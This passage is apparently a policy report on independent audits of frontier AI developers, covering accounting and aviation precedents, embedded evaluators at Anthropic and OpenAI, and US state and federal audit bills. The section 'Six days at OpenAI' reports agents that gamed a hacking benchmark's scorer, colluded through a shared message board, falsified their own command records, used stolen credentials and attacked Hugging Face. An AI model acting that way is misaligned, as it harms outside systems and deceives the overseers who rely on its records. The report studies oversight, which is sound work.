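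Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was a huge account for the Houston office, where the partners who signed its audit worked. An evaluator with hundreds of clients could likewise be vulnerable to pressure from one AI developer if one team's jobs depend on that developer.

Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them. A levy, mostly on listed companies, pays for it. Congress also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and required the lead partner on an audit to be replaced after five years. Companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors now hires them. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they examined, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for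 its opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

An AI version of this board would start from a worse position. The accounting board had decades of written rules to enforce. Bad accounts also tend to be discovered eventually, because a company that has invented its profits runs short of cash. If an auditor wrongly approves a safeguard against a rare catastrophe, the mistake may go unnoticed for years.

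The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers check their employer's designs on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it added software that could push the plane's nose down, and later made that software much more powerful without fully informing the FAA officials who needed to know. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A House committee reported in 2020 that roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees with this delegated authority. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who held that authority said they had perceived undue pressure.

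Those employees had excellent access and the right skills, but their promotions depended on Boeing. The comparison fits AI developers that assess themselves, as the EU allows for hiring tools, better than it fits METR, whose staff don't work for the developer. American aviation had also maintained a good safety record through decades of delegation, with binding technical standards and public crash investigations. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the people who exercise delegated authority and made it illegal for their managers to interfere.

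### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach led to the closest thing AI has had to a crash investigation by outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store, and eventually attacked Hugging Face.

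Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. It listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only being tested?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they actively conceal their actions?
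6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last one, which was planned as two days on site. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data in their private draft reports, OpenAI invited them back twice, for two more days each time.

The investigators first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their last return visit, they got 1,196, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. To check for missing agents, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board, although many transcripts had small pieces missing.

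With this material and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers, METR could answer most of its questions in detail. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 had joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and in over 7% of the transcripts the investigators found an agent that had run one command but made it look like another. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and easy to spot.

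The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, an internal prototype. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore had a record of what the model did in one week but couldn't test how it would act in a slightly different situation. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. Agents had gained administrator rights over a system running the message board by July 19, and OpenAI copied the board's contents on July 20. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the contents but couldn't rule it out.

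Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read, so the team gave most of the reading to copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits. That model had taken part in the breach and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary failed to make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. The investigators caught no outright lies but weren't confident that they would have noticed any. The team members were outsiders, but they relied mainly on a model made by the company under investigation, which is the weakness Ghanem and Al-Bander warn about.

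OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The private report quoted the agents' reasoning over 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 word-for-word quotations in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. The investigators stated at the top that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, so readers can at least see how far the redactions affected the result.

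The limits on scope probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans to fix the problems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's own account, that the company didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened because its monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, but METR's team didn't see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

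The transcripts improved because OpenAI chose to help, and a developer with more to hide could have stopped helping after the first two days. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would not have needed an invitation to return.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff received company computers, desks and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. IT之家 adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in certain categories. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture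 and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, get less access and less freedom to publish.

METR's earlier terms were more restrictive. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR prepared private reports for the participating companies, which then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. Before Claude Mythos 5.1's release in September, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model's answers and written reasoning, along with benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could edit the resulting summary, and METR signed off on the final text.

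Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a larger assessment, which ran from August 12 to October 29. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

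The evaluators also found a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports. The public August report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. The private version gave a best estimate just under 2 and added that a figure above 2 was plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator who had seen only the public report could not have made that criticism with much confidence.

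However, readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the main result. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The terms of the assessment let Anthropic remove any non-public information, a broader standard than the set categories it announced in October. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

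A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. On December 4, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Members of Parliament therefore have to rely on a nonprofit that they didn't appoint and can't question about the evidence.

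The critic SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and holds no power that Anthropic can't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Some years ago, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied being an auditor and disclaimed any intention "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability".

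Gyges is right about power, since a voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as the developer wants it. The criticism of METR's independence is harder to judge. In its November reports, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on a point the company cared about, which a captured evaluator would have avoided. But the disagreement was only between "just under 2" and "about 2". Only a much less welcome finding, such as advice to withdraw a profitable model, would show how METR and Anthropic behave when a lot of money is at stake.

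OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internals). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If a developer releases a new model every two months, a 60-day delay means readers learn of a fault in one model just as the next one replaces it.

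Using four organisations makes OpenAI's assessors harder to silence, because one can publish what another leaves out. That protection is weaker if their scopes are so narrow that no two examine the same thing. Independence from the developer's competitors matters too. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, in 2025. METR is now embedded in both companies, so an error in its methods could affect the public's view of both.

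### How many people can do this work

METR appears in all of these cases, which suggests that few organisations can do such evaluations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Evaluators also have to keep what they learn secure. METR had two security incidents in 2026, and attackers stole a key to public models in one of them, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

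METR's study of research speed took about 27 person-weeks to cover one subject at one company. At that rate, a full annual audit covering ten subjects would occupy about six people for a year, and auditing ten developers would take only about 60. Those 60 would be hard to find, because they must understand how developers train and test frontier models, and most people with that knowledge work for developers or could easily get a job with one. Accountants must wait a year before taking a senior finance job at a company they audited. A similar rule for AI auditors would protect independence but might put off some of the few candidates.

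There are many more auditors for ordinary AI systems. The British government estimated in 2024 that 524 companies sold AI assurance in the UK, of which 84 specialised in it. An auditor of the CV-screening tool needs to know statistics, employment law and some machine learning, all of which universities already teach.

Formal qualifications have begun to appear, mostly for this second market. ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, sets out what their auditors must know. The same year, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, launched an AI audit credential for people who already hold an audit qualification. Either would help an auditor judge whether a company keeps proper records of its model tests, but neither requires auditors to show that they can tell when a model is sandbagging.

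In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), Britain's government preferred certifying or registering individual professionals to accrediting whole firms, because accreditation needs settled standards to measure firms against. Even for individuals, it started with a group of experts who would draft a code of ethics and a list of necessary skills. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. California has gone straight to a registry, and the federal FRONTIER Act would license firms. A licensing office with no agreed test of competence will have to judge applicants by their past work, which favours organisations that developers have already given access.

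Whether an audit duty creates its own profession depends on how hard the work is to learn. The EU's data protection law required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer from 2018, and IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, estimated that about 500,000 had registered one within a year. But when stricter EU rules for medical devices took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had qualified to apply them. The EU later gave makers of existing devices until as late as 2028 to comply, because the few qualified bodies couldn't assess them all in time.

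Frontier audits look more like the medical case. Illinois has left about 18 months between its law and the first audits, which is long enough to train an experienced engineer in audit methods but not to train an accountant in machine learning. If there are too few good auditors by then, developers will still have to hire someone, and the Illinois law doesn't let the state reject a weak auditor in advance. A licensing scheme avoids that problem but can leave developers with no auditor. But demand attracts money, as Accenture's plans show, and the $1 billion it expects to spend could train many people.

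### A few insiders or many outsiders

Many outsiders with little access could in theory make up for one insider who keeps quiet. Suppose each outsider has a 5% chance of finding a given fault and always publishes. Seven who work independently have a 30% chance between them, the same as the timid insider at the start of this section. But outsiders often run similar tests on the same public product. If their results were as closely correlated as those of the AI judges that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, even a hundred outsiders would have only about an 11% chance, little more than two independent ones. Adding different kinds of testers helps more than adding more of the same kind, because a nurse, a fraud investigator and a teenager will try things on a chatbot that a hundred engineers wouldn't.

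Outsiders could not find some faults, however many of them looked. Nobody outside Anthropic could have compared the two versions of its risk report, and nobody outside OpenAI could have read the agents' messages. The same applies to the in-house frontier model. But an outsider could detect bias in the CV-screening tool without the vendor's cooperation, by collecting enough evidence from the thousands of applicants and employers who each hold a piece of it.

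Outsiders also have less to lose. In the discussion under Buck's post, a member of Redwood wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" to the organisation. Such outsiders can criticise embedded evaluators as well as developers, but only if they have information to work from. METR's table of withheld evidence gives them a little. They would have much more if a second team, chosen by neither the developer nor METR, could spend a week in the same building reading the unredacted report and then publish whether it agreed. With three people, this review would take about a tenth of the work that went into the original assessment, and the trade secrets would stay in the building.

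## How audit requirements pass or fail in legislatures

In 2025, legislators in California and New York included annual outside audits in frontier AI bills but removed them before the final votes. A year later, Illinois enacted an audit requirement in a bill that passed its Senate 52 to 5 and its House 110 to 0. The Illinois audit is narrower than the one New York dropped, and by then OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

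### California's two bills

California state senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required annual compliance audits from 2026. That summer's amendments kept the audit clause but dropped a planned new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom mainly criticised the bill for regulating models by size and cost, regardless of their use. He didn't single out the audits, so the veto doesn't show that audits were unacceptable on their own.

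Newsom then convened a group of frontier AI experts, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, and in June 2025 the group recommended third-party assessments. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had no audit clause until July. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the committee's amendments added third-party assessments to carry out the group's recommendation, along with a $100 million revenue threshold. Developers wouldn't have needed an auditor until 2030.

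Amendments to California's SB 53 on September 5, 2025 removed its audit requirement and limited the heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that these changes made OpenAI's complaints about stifling innovation look even weaker. The committee that had added the audits approved the bill without them on September 11, by 12 votes to 1, and Newsom signed it on September 29, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

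The public record doesn't show who asked for the audit clause to be removed from SB 53. Wiener's spokesman attributed the late amendments to talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener held discussions with the trade group TechNet. When the newspaper asked who was behind particular edits, his staff replied that they were "unable to answer these questions". Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the clause was removed, but that doesn't show that it wanted the removal.

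### New York's audit disappeared before the governor's rewrite

Alex Bores, the assembly member behind New York's RAISE Act, started from a list of four things AI companies should do, including having a third party review their safety plans. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced in March, required an annual audit from the day the law took effect. The auditor would have checked compliance with a section that required "appropriate safeguards" and banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An auditor can't confirm compliance with those duties without judging whether the safeguards are good enough, so the clause in effect required an adequacy assessment.

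The amended *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), printed on June 9, has no audit clause, and both houses passed it three days later. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that the audits had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter published by the free-market R Street Institute, had objected to the clause, citing its section number. Neither source shows who had the clause removed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights blames months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

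Neither the bill that both houses of New York's legislature passed in June 2025 nor the final law requires an audit, but two later accounts say otherwise. The NYU centre writes that New York had initially passed an audit requirement, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies as large.

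In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's whole text with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes an apparent stalemate, after which legislative leaders won some provisions back. They gave up the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. In return, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), they kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and got a new oversight office funded by developers.

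During this fight, the American Innovators Network, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising from the start of June, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. In December, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attacked Bores, who was running for Congress. An unnamed source told Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," referring to Hochul. The governor's spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions, and Bores himself had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign. The December attack can't explain why the bill lost its audit requirement, which had been removed six months earlier.

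New York and California both kept a weak substitute for an audit requirement. New York's final text, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a large developer to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. California has the same rule, and in either state a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

### What Illinois gave up to get an audit

Illinois lawmakers built on the California and New York laws by adding annual audits, which they kept despite opposition. Dougherty reports that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against the bill. The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress opposed it. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, they argued that audits were premature without certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Google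 and Meta belong to the first two groups but may not have shared their view of the bill.

| Bill | Audit clause | Developers covered (all above 10^26 operations) | First audits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Annual compliance audit | Training cost above $100 million | 2026 | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| RAISE Act, March 2025 | Annual, including whether safeguards were appropriate | More than $100 million spent on training | When the law took effect | Clause removed by June 9, 2025 |
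| SB 53, July 2025 | Annual third-party audit | Revenue threshold of $100 million | 2030 | Clause removed September 5, 2025 |
| SB 315 | Annual compliance audit | More than $500 million in revenue | 2028 | Signed July 6, 2026 |

The revenue threshold removed many possible opponents by exempting small companies. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million and 10% for one that brings in $10 million. Because of the exemption, opponents can't easily argue that audits would crush start-ups. However, the threshold also exempts developers with powerful models and little revenue.

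Delaying the start of an audit requirement answers the objection that there are too few auditors. Postponement may have helped, but it wasn't enough to win over opponents in California, where SB 53's audit clause failed despite a delay of more than four years. The Illinois legislature passed its audit requirement with a much shorter delay.

Judging by the comparison with New York, the narrow scope probably mattered more than the delay. Illinois has no equivalent of the "appropriate safeguards" duty in the March 2025 RAISE text, so its auditor doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. TechNet still complained that the audits would be too subjective. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped to shape the bill, acknowledged to Dougherty that under the compromise a company can do everything in its framework "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He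 called the law a huge step forward and said the next step was for outsiders to judge whether models are ready for release.

### Legal protection in exchange for an audit

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had state-approved private bodies certify AI models. A developer that chose certification would have gained a legal defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

Such a defence could be worth far more than an audit costs. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $5 billion lawsuit, an expected loss of $100 million. If certification halves that chance, it cuts the expected loss by $50 million a year, so the developer has good reason to pay $1 million for an audit that no law requires. But the defence would make it harder for people harmed by the model to win compensation. Developers would also prefer the certifier least likely to refuse them, so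 the state would have to police certifiers closely.

Lawmakers had reworked SB 813 into a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) by the time Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it is unclear how much of the original legal protection survived. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains that Wiener had made SB 53 easier to pass by leaving out any new liability for developers. That also weakened the SB 813 bargain, because legal protection is worth less when lawmakers aren't threatening new liability.

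The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of competing private verifiers, now supports a compulsory version. It welcomed the federal FRONTIER Act because under it the government would set one public standard, license several verifiers and revoke the licence of any that did poor work.

### National audits in exchange for state powers

Congress, unlike any state, can offer developers relief from differing state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft combined twice-yearly third-party audits of the largest developers with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

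In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Laws on the use of AI would have stayed in force, so New York City could have kept its audits of hiring tools. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

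Safety groups disliked the trade. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

On audits alone, the draft would have added more auditing than it displaced, since only Illinois had voted for annual frontier audits, and those wouldn't start until 2028. But states would have lost the chance to try stronger rules, such as the embedded evaluators that California's ASSURE Act would require. If a federal law displaces state audits on the day it passes but its own audits start two years later, developers could also go without any required audit in between.

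Obernolte and Trahan drew the FRONTIER Act from this draft and introduced it as a separate bill in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). On September 15, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed parts of the bill, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate for third-party audits.

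*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes Senate talks on a different bargain between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a legal duty to design against catastrophic risks, the federal government could block some unsafe models, and state AI laws would be preempted. The negotiators disagree over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. Such a deal could replace Illinois's audits with government testing, leaving no role for private auditors. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text.

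The White House has opposed state rules more clearly than it has opposed audits. In December 2025, President Trump promised an executive order creating "One Rulebook" for AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. Trump's June 2026 order set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release (ML Strategies, 2026). A developer could support voluntary review and still oppose a compulsory audit.

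### Company support and the lack of methods

OpenAI's position has changed more than Anthropic's. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and argued that Congress should set such rules. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both supported Illinois's bill in 2026, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators in April that the federal government was still best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". Her testimony suggests that OpenAI cared at least as much about uniform rules as about the audits.

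The governors who signed these laws also blamed the federal government for not acting. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, said that many in Congress and the White House were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation. According to Route Fifty, Hochul wrote on X that she cared about protecting people from AI's harms and the federal government didn't. But she had asked for a far weaker law than the one her legislature passed.

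Supporters and opponents agree that audit methods are unfinished. A federal framework published on OpenAI's website includes third-party audits and would tie government purchasing to safety requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the plan as a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites, because its most important requirements rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. NetChoice and its allies made a similar argument against SB 315. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that a deadline will encourage development of the missing methods, and that checking a company's promises is easier than judging whether its model is safe. This reply is stronger for Illinois's compliance audit than for the federal bill's adequacy assessment.

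### Why 2026 was different

The Hugging Face breach came too late to explain the change in Illinois. Legislators passed SB 315 in May and Pritzker signed it on July 6. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on July 21, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed within two days, but its sponsors had already proposed audits in June.

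At the signing, Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, cited three earlier events: a mass shooting he described as AI-inspired, an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. His remarks show how he justified the law, but they don't show that those events changed any legislator's vote. The breach could have influenced later decisions, such as OpenAI's endorsement in September. The effect of the summer's incidents is easiest to see in proposals that go beyond compliance audits, such as California's ASSURE Act, whose sponsor explicitly cites them.

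Company endorsements fit the timing better. OpenAI complained about SB 53 in 2025 but supported SB 315 in 2026, even though the second bill required audits. It is harder for a trade group to call audits unworkable when companies that would have to pay for them endorse the bill. But the companies may have supported SB 315 because its audit was narrow and California law already required them to publish frameworks, so their support doesn't show that they would accept a much more demanding audit.

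Illinois also had less to lose than California. No leading frontier developer has its headquarters in Illinois, so a threat to leave the state would have meant little. This explanation is conjecture, since the vote totals don't show why legislators voted as they did.

The evidence for public opinion is weaker still. A voter who tells a pollster that AI needs more regulation could be satisfied by a law with or without audits, and California passed one without them. The November midterm elections came after the Illinois law, the federal bill and California's auditor laws, so they could have affected these measures only if politicians acted with the campaign in mind. Every seat in the Illinois House was up for election that year and nobody there voted against SB 315, which suggests that members saw little electoral danger in supporting it but doesn't show that the audits won votes.

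### Staff, money and powers

Of the two states, only Illinois requires audits, but New York's regulator is more clearly funded. The RAISE Act puts a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Large frontier developers must register with the office and share its running costs, so legislators wouldn't have to find the money in the general budget every year. If the office cost $5 million a year and five developers paid equal shares, each would pay $1 million, and the office could employ about 20 people at $250,000 each. The office can write rules and must publish an annual report from 2028, but it has no auditors' reports to use.

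In Illinois, only the attorney general's office can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its lawyers would need technical help to decide, for example, whether an auditor should have seen a training run's logs. The state's emergency management agency could reduce such disputes by publishing guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests, though the guidance wouldn't be binding.

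The maximum fines are large enough to discourage a developer from skipping the audit, since officials would notice. Over two years, a developer that did so could save about $2 million in audit fees and face $4 million in fines. But the fines are much too small to discourage a profitable breach of the developer's own framework. A developer that ignored a safety test it had promised to run and released a model 30 days early, earning $20 million a day, would gain $600 million and risk a $1 million fine for a first violation. The RAISE Act as introduced would have set the fine at up to 5% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $50 million if that computing cost $1 billion. That is still far less than the gain, but the maximum fine would have grown with the size of the models.

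The federal official running the FRONTIER Act's scheme would have a manageable number of verifiers' reports to read, since five very large developers would produce at least ten a year. Recognising a poor report would be harder, because it takes the same scarce skills as writing a good one. Fathom also wants the government to be able to push a company to fix weaknesses early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent.

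Legal powers achieve little without staff to look for violations, as New York City found with its hiring-tool audits. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would add audits overseen by the state's existing office. Developers could choose their own verifier at first, but from January 2029 they could hire only accredited ones. The office would have until July 2028 to write rules on accreditation and on how much access verifiers get. Leaving access to the office would spare legislators a dispute over technical details, but developers could reopen it when the office drafts its rules. The bill has no exception for a year in which the office has accredited nobody, so a delay in accreditation could leave every large developer unable to comply.

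## Which compromises on audit rigour are worth accepting

Supporters of the Illinois law accepted an audit that checks only compliance, and nobody in the state's House voted against the law. The case for taking such a deal is that even a light audit finds some serious defects, that legislators can strengthen it once auditors have more practice and better methods, and that the strong version would not pass, so rejecting the light one means having no audit.

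A light audit may be worth accepting even if it never improves, because it could still be better than no audit. But it is a bad compromise if it misses the defects that matter, or if requiring a deep audit was politically feasible.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers here are invented. One system in ten has a serious defect. A light audit detects 40% of defects and a deep one 80%, and each wrongly flags 5% of sound systems. The light law has an 80% chance of passing and the deep law 30%. For 1,000 systems, the results are as follows:

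| | Light audit | Deep audit |
|---|---|---|
| Defective systems detected (of 100) | 40 | 80 |
| Sound systems wrongly flagged (of 900) | 45 | 45 |
| Clean reports | 915 | 875 |
| Defective systems with a clean report | 60 | 20 |
| Chance of a defect after a clean report | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 30% |
| Expected share of defects detected | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The last row shows the chance that the law passes multiplied by the chance that its audit detects a defect. If campaigners have only one attempt and must choose which bill to back, the light law is the better choice, and remains so as long as its audit detects more than 30% of defects.

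The ranking reverses if the light audit detects only 5% of the defects that matter. Its expected share falls to 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, a sixth of the deep law's share. At that detection rate, the audit also flags defective systems no more often than sound ones, so a clean report leaves the chance of a defect unchanged at 10%.

The same audit could have both detection rates. A light audit of a frontier developer might often detect that staff skipped a promised test, but rarely that a model was underperforming on purpose. In the experiments described earlier, auditors limited to queries did worst when someone had deliberately hidden the fault. Campaigners who care mainly about hidden faults should therefore be much less willing to accept a light audit than those who care mainly about carelessness.

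### What people do with a clean report

Casper and colleagues warn that poor audits can help developers look safe without investing enough in safety. Customers may then use the audited systems more.

In the example, 100 defective systems are in use before the audit. If developers withdraw everything the light audit flags, 60 remain. If customers then use the remaining systems 67% more because of the clean reports, defective systems get as much use as before, and any further increase leaves the public worse off than with no audit. The deep audit leaves 20 defective systems, so use would have to rise to five times its original level to cancel the benefit. An audit that detects 5% of defects leaves 95, and an increase of just over 5% would cancel its benefit.

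Audit findings also have to lead to fixes. New York City's law on hiring tools "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing ecosystem that made hiring fairer, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The institute partly blames the law's theory of change, since employers didn't have to stop using a biased tool. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 public audits, but publishing more of them wouldn't solve this problem.

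Suppose developers fix only half of the problems a light audit finds because nobody can order them to fix more. Detecting 40% of problems then gets only 20% fixed, and the deep law is the better choice if it compels repairs. A light law with the power to order repairs may be better than a somewhat deeper one without it.

### Whether weak audit rules get stronger

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a LessWrong post, argues that legislators who require independent assessment of AI would only be accepting what other high-stakes industries have already learned. Many of those industries learned it from a disaster. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes asking several AI systems to score how much outside scrutiny various technologies had received over time. In their scores, scrutiny typically either jumped after an incident that killed many people or rose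 very slowly over decades, though Brundage warns readers not to take the details too seriously.

European rules on medical devices fit that pattern. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. TÜV made eight visits in ten years, announced them in advance, and never examined the implants or the company's business records. French authorities took the implants off the market in 2010. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced visits at least every three years. A 2017 regulation made these visits compulsory, but only every five years. It took effect in 2021, 11 years after the scandal.

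Reforms after a scandal don't always fix the weakest part of a system. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign agencies to such securities. The final law ordered a study of the idea instead, and issuers still choose who rates their securities. Congress strengthened supervision of the agencies but left the conflict of interest in place.

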